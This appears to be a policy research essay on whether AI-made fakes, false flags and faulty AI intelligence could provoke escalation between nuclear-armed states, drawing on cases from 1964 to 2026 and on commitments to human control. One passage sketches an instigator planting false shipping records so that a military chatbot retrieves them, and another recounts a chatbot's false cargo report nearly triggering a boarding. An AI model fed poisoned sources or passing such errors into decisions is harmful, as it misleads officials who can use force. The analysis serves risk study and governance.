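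In Johnson's second scenario, for example, B's software could quickly check the fake launcher reports against satellite images and radio signals. Messmer also thinks AI could help states verify arms control treaties. Regular checks would give B a record of where A normally keeps its launchers, and perhaps less reason to believe the worst.

Messmer also gives reasons AI could add to the risk. An AI system may report an attack when there is none, and operators may not be able to tell why. A system trained on peacetime data may also misinterpret events in a crisis, when an error would matter most.

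Even a very accurate system would leave leaders with a difficult judgement. Suppose it detects 99 per cent of real attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000. If the chance of an attack on an ordinary day is one in 100,000, an alarm is only about 9 per cent likely to be real. On the worst day of a crisis, leaders might put the chance of an attack at one in 100. The same alarm would then seem 99 per cent likely to be real, above even the 95 per cent threshold in the earlier example.

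That calculation also leaves out false alarms that an instigator designs to fool the system, because the false alarm rate comes from tests and past errors. The better the system's record, the less likely leaders are to suspect that an alarm was planted. Checking it against other sensors helps only if the instigator hasn't fooled those too.

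## Can false information push a government towards an attack?

Governments have attacked because of false information even when AI was not involved. On 4 August 1964, two American destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin reported that North Vietnamese boats were attacking them, although there were almost certainly no boats there. Within hours, the officer in command cabled that many of the reported contacts looked doubtful and suggested a full evaluation before any further action. The president ordered air strikes on North Vietnam the same day. No third party had deceived the Americans, and North Vietnam had no nuclear weapons. It is less clear whether a false report could lead a government to use force against a nuclear-armed state.

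### What each side expects

Johnson and the sceptics can both accept that false reports sometimes reach leaders, so an example of a minister repeating a fake fits either view. They disagree about what happens once someone in authority believes a false report. Johnson expects people under pressure to rely on intuition and to read new evidence as support for what they already fear. The sceptics' arguments imply that officials will check the evidence more carefully as they get closer to using force, because a mistake would have worse consequences for them.

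The most useful cases are therefore those in which a government has begun to prepare an attack. If Johnson is right, such errors should usually be discovered late, by luck, or only after fighting starts, whereas if the sceptics are right, routine checks should catch most of them, especially when the opponent is dangerous.

### The false Israeli threat of 2016

On 20 December 2016, the website AWD News published an invented story in which Israel's defence minister threatened to destroy Pakistan with nuclear weapons if it sent ground troops to Syria. The story named the minister as Moshe Yaalon, who had resigned seven months earlier. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, evidently believed the story. He wrote on Twitter that Israel was threatening nuclear retaliation and had forgotten that "Pakistan is a Nuclear state too".

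Israel's defence ministry replied, also on Twitter, that Yaalon had never said this and that the report was entirely false. Asif then wrote that Pakistan's nuclear programme was only a deterrent and that his country wanted to live in peace. The exchange ended there, with no sign that either country had moved forces.

This is an observed case of the second link, since a deception reached a cabinet minister in a nuclear-armed state. The third link also held briefly, because Asif blamed Israel for a threat it had not made. But he only issued a public warning, which is easy for a politician to do. He also could not have ordered a nuclear launch on his own, since that authority belongs to a council that the prime minister chairs.

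Israel's denial seems to have worked even though Israel and Pakistan have no diplomatic relations. They share no border and had no forces facing each other, so Asif could wait for an answer without putting anyone in danger. A denial would probably be less effective between neighbours already fighting, as India and Pakistan were in May 2025, when false material also circulated.

The first link is missing, because nobody has shown that the story's author wanted to set Israel and Pakistan against each other. Whoever ran the website may only have wanted readers. The story also didn't need AI, since Asif believed a crude fake that anyone could have disproved by looking up the name of Israel's defence minister. AI would probably help a forger more at a later stage, when analysts compare a claim with other evidence and the forger needs many fakes that agree with one another.

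### Deepfakes and the people who see them

A deepfake is a realistic video, image or recording made or altered with AI. Dumbacher (2025), in *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday*, argues that deepfakes threaten nuclear stability even if people keep control of the decision to launch. The United States has said that a human will remain "in the loop" for those decisions, and Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in 2024 that humans should control them. These commitments don't cover the evidence that the decision-maker receives.

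The Foreign Affairs essay gives two real examples. A few weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, a widely shared deepfake showed President Volodymyr Zelensky telling Ukrainians to lay down their weapons. In 2023, another deepfake led people to believe that President Vladimir Putin had interrupted state television to declare a full mobilisation. Both targeted the public rather than a government deciding whether to attack, and the supposed speaker or his office could disown them. Zelensky quickly did so with a video of his own.

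Dumbacher then describes a more extreme case, in which a deepfake convinces the leader of a nuclear-armed state that an enemy's first strike is under way. An AI-supported intelligence system might also raise a false alarm about an enemy's mobilisation, or about an attack with a dirty bomb, which spreads radioactive material with ordinary explosives. The argument for these cases rests on a scenario. The deepfaked first strike is the weakest part, because governments look for missile launches with satellites and radars, and their readings would contradict the video. A fake is more likely to affect how a leader interprets other evidence. For example, a leader who had just watched a convincing fake recording of enemy commanders planning an attack might find an ambiguous radar signal easier to believe.

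Dumbacher recommends that people keep control of early-warning systems as well as launches, at least until engineers can prevent hallucinations and spoofing. A hallucination is a false statement that an AI system produces without anyone intending it. Spoofing usually means deliberately feeding a system false signals. Human control would help with many hallucinations. In 1983, the Soviet duty officer Stanislav Petrov recognised a false alarm, partly because a real attack was very unlikely to begin with so few missiles. But an instigator who understood how officers like Petrov think would try to produce an alarm that looked real to them.

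A fake can also reach a leader without passing through any intelligence service. In August 2024, when Donald Trump was a candidate, he posted AI-made images suggesting that the singer Taylor Swift and her fans supported him. He later said he knew nothing about them except that someone else had generated them. As president, in September 2025, he posted and removed an AI-made video in which he appeared to promise Americans access to "medbeds", imaginary machines that supposedly cure any illness. His press secretary said he had seen the video, posted it and taken it down.

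These posts show that AI-made material can go from the internet to a president's phone, and from there to millions of people, with little sign that anyone has checked it. They don't show that Trump was deceived. People share images that they know are fake, and he was better placed than anyone to know whether he had made the medbed announcement. Singer's report that fakes have misled heads of state is stronger evidence on the second link. Neither the posts nor the report shows that the fourth link would hold, because a leader who wants to use force has to involve the armed forces, whose staff have their own information.

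### The Chinese ship of 2026

In spring 2026, during the American war with Iran, a false intelligence report circulated across the American military. It warned that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme, and American forces made plans to intercept the ship. Lillis and Cohen (2026) described the case for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

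*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) describes how the mistake happened. An analyst in the military's Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence relating to the ship's manifest, which lists its cargo. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications) and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, and this format apparently made the claim look like the result of conventional analysis.

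Just before the planned operation, officials re-examined the intelligence behind the report, found the chatbot's mistake and called off the boarding.

CNN's account relies on four anonymous sources. All four reported a plan to intercept the ship, according to the CNN text quoted at length in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). Two of them said that armed personnel were preparing to board. One of those two, and another source, said that military aircraft were already in the air. Only one source said that the report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war". CNN could not determine what the ship was actually carrying or, as Feng (2026) notes in *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system.

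The American government has neither confirmed nor denied the story publicly. US Central Command, whose area includes the Middle East, did not immediately answer reporters' questions, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). A defence official told the Spanish news agency Europa Press that the department was committed to "rigorous verification" of intelligence, but would not discuss specific reports or alleged operational plans. Europa Press' *EEUU defiende su "verificación rigurosa" de Inteligencia* (2026) adds that President Trump barred CNN and two other news organisations from the White House that day over what he called fake news, but does not indicate whether this story was a reason. China's government had not commented by then.

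A few days later, Democratic senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton to let inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of American government departments, investigate without restrictions. The senators' letter refers to a "potential" AI hallucination and relies on public reporting, so it doesn't confirm CNN's account. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) points out that the material the senators released does not independently establish the failures.

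In CNN's account, the chatbot made the error and the analyst passed it on. No third party deceived anyone, so this is not a case of catalytic escalation. It does show false AI output reaching people who could use force, who then started to act on it. An instigator might try to produce the same result deliberately, for instance by planting false shipping records where such a chatbot would find them. The instigator would need to know which sources the chatbot used and hope that an analyst asked a question that led it to those records. The possibility is worth taking seriously, but CNN's account provides no evidence that anyone has tried it.

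Boarding a ship is also far from using nuclear weapons. In 1993, American intelligence wrongly concluded that another Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American warships followed it, and it spent weeks at sea before China agreed to an inspection in Saudi Arabia. The inspectors found none of the chemicals. China protested angrily, but there was no fighting. An armed boarding during a war would have been more dangerous than a negotiated inspection, and China's military is far stronger than it was in 1993. Even so, a fight aboard one ship could have led to nuclear war only if both governments had then chosen to escalate several more times.

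### Alarm and reassurance

People who find the case alarming can point out that nobody noticed the error until the analyst had accepted the chatbot's answer, others had accepted the analyst's report, and commanders had launched aircraft. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* cites officials who warn that mishaps with military AI could cause "catastrophic miscalculations". Schuler adds that American military and intelligence organisations use different AI systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying the systems' output. The problem may also worsen as people get used to chatbots, since Defense One (2026) describes research in which people scrutinised chatbots' answers less and less.

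The case can be read as reassuring because officials rechecked the underlying intelligence before boarding the ship, found the error and stopped. The sceptics would expect this if commanders become more careful as an operation approaches. In the Gulf of Tonkin, by contrast, doubts reached Washington in time to stop the strikes, but they went ahead anyway.

However, one success is weak evidence of how often such checks work. The success in the ship's case is only about twice as likely if reviewers catch 99 per cent of serious errors as it is if they catch half.

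In another case from the same war, people did not catch an error. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes an investigation into a missile strike that killed an estimated 120 children at an Iranian school in late February. According to the Los Angeles Times, the investigators found that the central failures were that someone missed a note from an intelligence analyst and that the military's systems didn't exchange information. This was the reverse of the failure with the ship, because a correct warning existed and did not stop the attack. It is unclear how much AI contributed. The senators' letter refers to reports that an AI targeting platform used outdated geographical data in a strike in Minab, apparently the same attack, but the two failures the Los Angeles Times describes could have occurred without AI.

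The sceptics could answer that a Chinese ship receives more scrutiny than one of thousands of targets in a country without nuclear weapons, which is plausible and fits their prediction. But an instigator would have reason to look for actions that seem routine to the people approving them and serious to the other state. The drone strike on B's headquarters in the earlier example is such an action if A's officers believe they sent the drone against artillery.

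How much a check helps also depends on what the reviewer looks at. Suppose three reviewers each miss one false report in five. If they work from separate evidence and their mistakes are independent, all three will miss the same false report only 0.8 per cent of the time (0.2³). If they all read the same finished document, and nothing in it reveals the error, the figure stays near 20 per cent. A chatbot that writes in the standard format makes this worse by removing the awkward wording or odd layout that might have made a reader suspicious. The officials who stopped the boarding seem to have succeeded because they checked the information behind the document. Tian Feng, a Chinese AI specialist whom Feng quotes, recommends the same traditional practice of checking information against several sources.

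A cargo ship moves slowly, and the American forces could choose when to board it. A government warned of incoming missiles may have only minutes, so it might not be able to repeat the check that worked here. The alarming reading is also limited, because an analyst's report on a ship's cargo is a different kind of evidence from a missile warning, which governments try to confirm with separate sensors. The case is most informative about the conventional clashes that Horowitz and colleagues describe. For those clashes, it gives modest support to both readings, since officials began an operation on a false report that nobody had checked properly, but checked it before using force.

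### Records that would help decide

The American military presumably holds records that could show how long officials took to question the report and how close the boarding was when they did. If they found the error with hours to spare, in a review that every such operation must pass, the sceptics' case would be much stronger. If they found it because one officer happened to ask an extra question while the boarding party was waiting to go, Johnson's case would be much stronger.

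The chatbot's logs might also show whether it gave a firm answer to a neutral question or agreed after the analyst suggested nuclear components. The second case would resemble what Johnson expects of people who already fear the worst. Approval records would show how senior the officials who accepted the report were, and whether the plan still needed permission from someone who might have refused it for other reasons, such as the risk of a clash with China.

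The number of similar errors matters more than any detail of this one. Let N be the number of AI-assisted intelligence reports in a year, e the share that contain a serious error and m the share of those errors that reviewers miss. The number that get through is N × e × m. With invented values of 10,000 reports, 1 per cent with errors and 1 per cent of those missed, one false report gets through each year. If the number of reports tripled and hurried reviewers missed 3 per cent of errors, nine would get through. Better AI could lower e and offset some of this increase. The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy to create an "AI-first" force will probably raise N, but only internal audits could reveal e and m.

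Publicly known cases can't replace such audits because they are not a representative sample. A strike that kills children is hard to hide, but the military can keep a cancelled operation secret, and this one became public only months later through anonymous sources. Successful checks may therefore be more common than news coverage suggests. Secrecy also hides narrow escapes, and some false reports may have led to actions that nobody has yet recognised as mistakes.

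Only Chinese records, not American ones, would show whether China's government knew that American forces were preparing to board the ship, and what orders it had given for such a case. Shen Yi of Fudan University, whom Feng also quotes, wants the two countries to set up ways of stopping technical failures from becoming security crises, and says this would not require them to share algorithms or sensitive data. For 2016, the important records are Pakistan's, which would show whether Asif asked any intelligence official about the story before he responded, and whether the armed forces ever treated the threat as real.

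## Can the real culprit be identified in time?

The officials who called off the boarding of the Chinese ship had to find out whether a report was true. After a real attack, the damage is clear, and officials must find out who caused it. In the opening example, A and B have both lost radars, and each must decide whether to believe the traces that lead to the other. Catalytic escalation occurs only if one of them acts before discovering the mistake. The third link therefore depends on how long investigators need and how long leaders will wait for them.

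### What a cyberattack, a drone and a missile leave behind

An intruder in a computer network leaves records of connections, altered files and often some of the software used in the break-in. The victim's technicians usually examine this evidence first, followed by security companies, police and intelligence agencies. Most intruders reach their target through other people's computers, so investigators have to trace the attack back one machine at a time, and may need the owner's consent or a court order for each. Even when they find the last machine, they still don't know who was using it or who gave the order. Investigators also compare the software with that from earlier attacks, because hacking groups tend to reuse their tools. It may take days to find the first good reason to doubt the obvious suspect, and identifying the culprit with confidence can take weeks to years.

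A drone leaves wreckage, and sometimes a radar track and witnesses. On 4 August 2026, a drone carrying explosives turned up near a Ukrainian plane at Leipzig/Halle airport in Germany. The German government accused Russia four weeks later, on 1 September, according to ABC News' *Germany blames Russia for last month's attempted drone attack at Leipzig airport* (2026). Interior Minister Alexander Dobrindt said investigators recognised the drone's configuration, components, explosives and detonator from other Russian operations and from the war in Ukraine. He also relied on police work and secret intelligence. Germany closed a Russian consulate and proposed new sanctions, but did not use force. The inquiry was still open on 12 September, when Euronews' *Drone attack on Leipzig* (2026) described two suspects, one with reported links to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency.

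Familiar parts alone would be weak proof, because someone else might use them to incriminate Russia. Russian propagandists exploited this doubt. According to the Lithuanian news site 15min's *Kas pasiuntė droną su sprogmenimis?*, they said German investigators suspected Ukraine of staging the attack to frame Russia. The possibility of a false flag therefore gives guilty states an excuse as well as putting innocent ones at risk, and a government that always suspected a false flag would seldom punish anyone.

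A missile is easier to trace because satellites detect the heat of the launch and radars follow the flight. A warning centre can learn within minutes where a land-based missile came from. If a submarine fired the missile, these sensors show only which patch of sea it came from, not whose submarine fired it, which was the problem in Kahn's example of the two destroyed cities. Nuclear forensics after an explosion would probably take days or weeks. Before the explosion, leaders mainly need to know whether the missile is real, and they can't learn that from its apparent launch site.

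### Solar Sunrise, 1998

In February 1998, intruders broke into at least 11 US Department of Defense computer systems, in a case later code-named Solar Sunrise. The National Security Archive (2023) recounts that the United States was then sending about 2,000 Marines and a third aircraft carrier to the Persian Gulf, because Iraq was obstructing United Nations weapons inspectors. The systems were unclassified, but some of them handled the logistics for moving those forces. Investigators traced some of the connections through an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates that was one of the few gateways into Iraq.

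In *America's Fight against Terrorism* (1998), Richard Clarke, then in charge of counterterrorism at the White House, recalled that for several days officials believed Iraq was trying to cripple the American build-up. John Hamre, the deputy defense secretary, remembered a more tentative suspicion. In Kozaryn's *Hamre Acts to Hamper Hackers* (1998), he says that after about a week officials thought they were probably dealing with ordinary hackers but could not be sure because of the foreign connection. After about three weeks, investigators identified two teenagers in Cloverdale, California, one of whom said he did it for the power, and an older Israeli teenager who had guided them.

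Much of the delay came from getting legal permission to collect evidence. Clarke mentions court orders from nine federal districts. Harvard University, whose machines the intruders had also used, handed over records on 13 February, but according to an FBI memo written 11 days later, agents were still collecting consent from Harvard's users to copy its computers in full. Michael Vatis, who led a new centre that brought several agencies together, nevertheless thought their cooperation had made the investigation fast.

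The United States was already threatening to bomb Iraq over the inspections. The Pentagon responded to the intrusions by forming a crisis team and working in 24-hour shifts, but neither Clarke nor Hamre mentions any plan to strike because of them. If the bombing had begun in the first week, the false link to Iraq would have looked like another reason for it, and officials would have had no time to test the link.

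Nobody had tried to frame Iraq. The route and timing created the suspicion by accident, which supports Johnson's view that people in a crisis fit unrelated events into one enemy plan. But the same officials corrected themselves within about a week, while the crisis was still going on. Solar Sunrise is therefore an observed case of a government suspecting the wrong state, but not of one acting on that mistake.

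### False North Korean traces at the 2018 Winter Olympics

On 9 February 2018, a cyberattack on the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, disrupted internet access, broadcasts and the Games' website during the opening ceremony. Some spectators couldn't print their tickets, which left seats empty. This time the attackers did plant evidence against another country, nuclear-armed North Korea.

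The Russian security company Kaspersky found the planted evidence on 13 February. Part of the attackers' program carried a digital fingerprint identical to one in software from Lazarus, a hacking group linked to North Korea. Kaspersky later wrote on its research site, Securelist, that the match had "seemed too good to be true", so it held back from naming anyone. On 14 February, Recorded Future's *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* (2018) reported similarities to several groups' software and suggested that these similarities might be a false flag.

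In late February, about two weeks after the attack, two American officials said anonymously that the GRU had carried it out and had tried to make it look North Korean (Press Herald, 2018). Kaspersky published its proof of the forgery on 8 March (Reuters, *Olympics hack highlights emerging 'false flags' threat*, 2018). It had found that the fingerprint did not fit the rest of the program, and that another copy, apparently made in a hurry, lacked the forgery. The formal accusation came in October 2020, 32 months after the ceremony, when a grand jury charged six GRU officers over this and other attacks (U.S. Department of Justice, *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment*, 2020).

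For preventing a war, the four or five days it took experts to doubt the North Korean link, publicly or privately, matter more than the 32 months. A government can decide against retaliating if it has good reason to think the obvious suspect may be innocent, and investigators can often supply that reason long before they can name the culprit.

Published accounts give no sign that South Korea or the United States considered force. Some American officials feared that Russia might disrupt the closing ceremony too, but one of them called this "essentially a Korean problem". The setting was unusually calm. Athletes from both Koreas had marched together at the opening ceremony, and nobody had died in the attack. The attackers probably didn't want a war either. Analysts thought Russia was retaliating for its team's doping ban. If so, the false traces were meant to hide Russia's role. The case shows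 that a state will forge evidence against a nuclear-armed country, but not that it will do so to start a conflict with that country.

Quick exposure can also defeat older kinds of forgery. The political scientist Thomas Rid told the Press Herald that Soviet intelligence distributed fake Ku Klux Klan leaflets threatening African athletes before the 1984 Olympics in Los Angeles. The American government quickly revealed the source, and no African athletes withdrew.

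### Turla's use of Iranian hackers, disclosed in 2019

Turla, a hacking group with suspected links to Russia, caused confusion that was harder to clear up because it used real Iranian tools. It broke into the systems of hackers suspected of working for Iran, stole their software and took over some of their access to other networks. It used both to spy on governments, universities and military organisations, mostly in the Middle East. The American National Security Agency (NSA, 2019) judged that the Iranian hackers were almost certainly unaware that Turla was doing this.

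Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had published warnings about two of the tools in late 2017 and early 2018, describing Turla's use of them but not their Iranian origin. In January 2018, someone using infrastructure linked to the Iranian group put a password-stealing program on a Middle Eastern organisation's network. In September, Turla put a very similar program on the same network, according to SC Media's *Russian cyber spies likely hijacked Iranian APT group's infrastructure to deliver backdoor*. In June 2019, the security company Symantec described an apparent hijacking in *Waterbug*. The British and American agencies disclosed their findings on 21 October, after a two-year investigation, according to Computer Weekly.

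The attacks would have looked Iranian to their victims. The NCSC's *UK and US intelligence exposes Turla group attack* reports attacks on more than 35 countries, but the NSA's text says only that Turla searched for one Iranian back door at addresses in at least 35 countries. It may not have broken into a network in each of them. After the first British warning, an analyst who found one of the tools could also have made the opposite mistake and blamed Turla for an Iranian break-in.

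Neither agency reports that a victim publicly blamed Iran or considered using force. Turla was stealing documents, and governments rarely go to war over espionage. Turla also had no apparent wish to be noticed, while an instigator would need to do something serious enough to provoke a response.

Even so, Turla is the most worrying of the three cases for the third link. Closer study exposed the planted evidence at the Olympics, but closer study of Turla's tools would have strengthened the case against Iran, just as studying the hijacked drone's wreckage would have strengthened the case against A. The agencies found the answer by comparing many victims and noticing that Iranian and Russian infrastructure had sometimes controlled the same implant in turn. A single victim might never have seen the pattern. Paul Chichester, the British centre's director of operations, said that its capabilities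 would "ultimately" identify attackers who hid behind others. That is less reassuring for a government that has to respond within a week than for a prosecutor.

### Minutes and days

Under launch on warning, leaders would have at most the 15 to 30 minutes that Singer describes, and less than ten if he is right about hypersonic weapons. In Solar Sunrise, officials needed about a week to conclude that Iraq was probably not involved.

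Most crises move more slowly. The Cuban missile crisis lasted 13 days. After gunmen killed civilians at Pahalgam, in Kashmir, in April 2025, India waited 15 days before striking Pakistan. In either period, investigators would have had time to raise the doubts they raised in 1998 and 2018, but not those in Turla's case, which took two years.

Some invented numbers illustrate the difference. Suppose investigators clear the wrongly accused state in half of all cases within five days, in half of the remaining cases within another five days, and so on. The table gives the share of cases in which leaders are still mistaken when they must decide, both for these investigators and for ones who are half as fast and twice as fast.

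| Time before leaders decide | Half cleared every 10 days | Half cleared every 5 days | Half cleared every 2.5 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| 3 days | 81% | 66% | 44% |
| 10 days | 50% | 25% | 6% |

The speed of the investigation matters a great deal when leaders have ten days to decide, but hardly at all when they have 15 minutes, because nearly every mistake then goes uncorrected. Johnson's argument is therefore far stronger for a state that must answer a missile warning at once than for one that can wait. If leaders who must respond at once believe a false warning, nobody can find out who planted it before they have to choose.

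The 15-minute clock matters only after the deception has worked. To start it, an instigator would have to make a missile attack seem real to several separate sensors. A cyberattack like Solar Sunrise wouldn't start it. Compared with such a cyberattack, a faked missile attack leaves less time to identify the instigator but is harder to make convincing.

A slow deception could also make a later false alarm more believable. Suppose B has spent a week blaming A for the attack on its radars when one of its remaining sensors gives an ambiguous warning. B's leaders have only minutes to interpret it, and the investigators need another week to clear A. The intrusion could therefore lead B to misread the warning, even if it didn't imitate a missile attack.

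Leaders may also decide before they have to. After the supposed attack in the Gulf of Tonkin, the United States could have waited for days with little danger to its ships, but the president ordered air strikes within hours. Fear of a second attack, public anger or a wish to look resolute can shorten the time a government gives itself to decide. In a double-sided attack, an investigator who has convinced one government may still have to convince the other.

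### How AI might change the investigation

*Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* describes two ways AI could make confident attribution impossible. AI might help people create weapons that are very hard to trace, such as sophisticated cyberattacks or diseases that spread unnoticed for a long time. It might also produce so much disinformation that nobody can tell who was responsible. The paper's underlying point is that only the prospect of getting caught deters an attacker, so poorer attribution would also make attempts more likely. The paper presents these effects as possibilities and does not estimate how much longer investigations would take.

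Nazir and Imtiaz report in *The Algorithm and the Bomb* that during the May 2025 conflict between India and Pakistan, AI-generated audio of a senior Pakistani commander declaring a nuclear alert spread on social media, along with fabricated satellite images of destroyed airfields. They say the fakes spread faster than any intelligence service could check them, and argue that a fake needn't persuade leaders if it creates enough uncertainty to make caution look weak.

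The fakes are a real example of AI adding to the confusion of a crisis between nuclear-armed states. However, they were about what one side was doing, and neither government doubted who was bombing it. Outsiders also can't easily verify the claim that intelligence services couldn't keep up, because the services rarely publish what they knew and when. A service with its own satellite pictures of an airfield might dismiss a fake image of it in minutes, even while millions of people were sharing it.

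AI plausibly helps investigators, but there is little evidence that it has shortened the tracing of a real attack. The argument for it rests mainly on the kind of work involved. Comparing a program with thousands of older ones, or looking for the same connection in records from many victims, is slow for people and well suited to software. This work exposed the forgery in 2018 and Turla's hijacking in 2019, so better tools might have shortened both investigations. In the Leipzig case, the German government publicly credited police work, recurring patterns and intelligence, and ABC News' account doesn't mention AI.

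Other parts of an investigation won't speed up much. Judges have to approve orders, companies have to hand over records, and police have to find the low-level agents who, according to Dobrindt, probably carried out the Leipzig plan. If an investigation takes 20 days and six of them are spent analysing data, making the analysis ten times faster saves only 5.4 days. That could still matter a great deal in a two-week crisis.

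Investigators could also reach wrong answers faster. The chatbot that misidentified the Chinese ship's cargo was quick, and its report looked professional. A system that has learned to connect certain tools with Iran might have blamed Iran for Turla's attacks within seconds. Such a system would help more if it were good at finding reasons to doubt the first answer, as Kaspersky's analysts did in 2018.

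Present evidence doesn't show whether AI helps forgers or investigators more, and the answer may depend on the kind of attack. Forged fingerprints leave contradictions that software can look for, but stolen tools leave few. The best way to expose the use of stolen tools is to compare evidence with other victims, which governments that don't trust each other do badly even with AI.

### What would settle the matter

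The three cases are a poor sample, because all of them ended with someone finding the culprit. A false flag that still fools everybody looks like an ordinary attack by the state that got the blame. Governments could improve the record by telling independent researchers, for every serious incident, including unsolved ones, when officials first suspected someone, when anyone first gave a good reason for doubt, and when officials reached a confident answer. Johnson's case would be stronger if good reasons for doubt have taken longer to emerge since investigators began using AI, and the sceptics' case would be stronger if they have emerged sooner and later evidence has not overturned more of the investigators' conclusions.

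Exercises could provide an answer sooner. Organisers would give teams of investigators realistic attacks whose culprit the organisers know, and let only some of the teams use AI. Only some cases would contain planted evidence, because otherwise a team that called every attack a false flag would score well. The organisers would record how often each team cleared an innocent state within 15 minutes, three days and ten days, and how often it confidently blamed the wrong state. To reliably detect an increase from 50 to 70 per cent in the share of cases cleared within three days, they would need about 90 cases with AI and 90 without, which is more than real incidents can provide.

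A second set of exercises should let one group use AI to prepare the deception while another uses it to investigate, since testing either side alone would exaggerate its advantage. Officials with authority over armed forces should also take part and choose a response while the investigation is still going on. The exercises would then test whether officials would wait for the truth, as well as how quickly investigators can find it.

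## Does human control over nuclear launch remove the danger?

Even a quick investigation can prevent a nuclear strike only if whoever controls the weapons is willing to wait for the findings. Many governments have promised that a person will always decide whether to launch. Sceptics often find this reassuring, but in Johnson's scenarios an instigator deceives the people who make that decision.

Both views can be right because they concern different steps between a forgery and a launch. A person who must approve every launch can refuse, which makes it less likely that a false belief leads to nuclear use. But the requirement doesn't stop a forgery from reaching that person or make it less convincing. How much the requirement protects against an instigator depends on how often people who believe false information refuse to act on it or begin to doubt it in time.

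### What governments have promised

The best-known commitment to human control is a single sentence from Presidents Biden and Xi's meeting in Lima, Peru, in November 2024. They "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). On military AI in general, they called only for prudent and responsible development. Biden's national security adviser said the two countries had never made such a statement before (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). The readout mentions no way of checking compliance. The commitment also covers only the final decision, so a president who orders a launch after seeing a forged recording would still be honouring it.

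American law mostly covers what happens after that decision. U.S. Congress' *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, part of the annual defence act, makes it national policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the working of the weapons, the checks that an order is genuine, and the principle that people must act to carry out the president's decision. Checking orders would help against an instigator who forges a launch order, but none of these safeguards applies to the evidence the president sees beforehand. In the same section, Congress welcomes the use of AI to strengthen the security of early-warning networks, provided that it doesn't expose strategic weapons to new risks. A Senate bill described in Congress Docket's *A bill to provide for limitations on the use of artificial intelligence* would also apply to the last step, by prohibiting the Defense Department from using AI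 to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

One older commitment also covers the information used in launch decisions. The United States, Britain and France promised human control over all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use in a 2022 paper for the United Nations. Shanahan (2025) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that the 2022 paper doesn't mention AI. The State Department put the same words into a draft declaration on military AI, but the final version doesn't mention nuclear weapons. Even this broader commitment requires only that people take part in informing leaders, not that they check the information against independent evidence.

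In December 2025, the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) went furthest, demanding human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems as a whole, which would include much of the warning network. The preamble expresses concern about intrusion and misleading AI outputs, the dangers closest to catalytic escalation, but the demands are about human control and include no specific measures against false information.

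The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations. Six of the nine nuclear-armed states voted against: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. Mennesson and Harjani (2026) report in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* that no nuclear weapon state voted in favour. Britain and France had already promised human control, so a vote against doesn't mean that a government wants machines to decide. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* links the American vote to President Trump's aim of dominating AI and to a wider American objection to global rules for the technology.

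The newest commitment extends beyond nuclear weapons. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, China, in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed to keep AI from acting autonomously in major military actions. This could matter for the conventional clashes that Horowitz and colleagues think a third party might provoke. But as Bessent explained it in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the agreement only requires that a human be "involved". The American plan to board a Chinese ship in spring 2026 would have met this standard, because people requested, circulated and acted on the false report. Bessent also mentioned "other safeguards" but did not specify them.

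Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have now said in some form that people will control the use of nuclear weapons, according to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, notes that governments have found it fairly easy to disavow an AI that launches weapons by itself but have not formally committed to renouncing one.

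Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, found broad support for human control but no clear definition of which actions it covers. Countries also define basic terms differently. In China, "nuclear command, control and communications" refers mainly to the software of technical control systems, while the American definition includes the infrastructure for monitoring a crisis and planning a response. Two governments could therefore sign the same commitment to human control and disagree about whether it applies to early warning.

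### What a person in charge can catch

Jack Shanahan, a retired American general, welcomes the agreement on human control but thinks it has drawn attention away from a harder problem, which is that AI may give leaders false confidence in what they know. The US Air Force alone has more than 100 separate systems for nuclear command, control and communications. Many conventional sensors, intelligence systems and data networks feed, or could feed, into them. An error in one system can pass into the next, and the person who receives the final output may not know that AI was involved.

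In September 2025, Shanahan wrote that he saw no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems or formal decision procedures. He was more worried about AI in the systems around them. For example, an analyst might use a chatbot to summarise reports about a rival's army, and the summary might go into a wider assessment that nuclear planners use to draw up options for the president. A mistake by the chatbot could then shape the president's choice even if every rule about who may launch a weapon remained in force. Shanahan wants national security leaders to require disclosure whenever someone uses generative AI in an assessment that supports nuclear options.

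He also quotes General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, as an example of the public assurances he would like nuclear-armed states to give. Cotton told senators that his command would use AI to speed up decisions and that AI would remain subordinate to people. Those two aims can conflict. A commander who gets a recommendation sooner might use the extra time to check it, but might instead be expected to act sooner.

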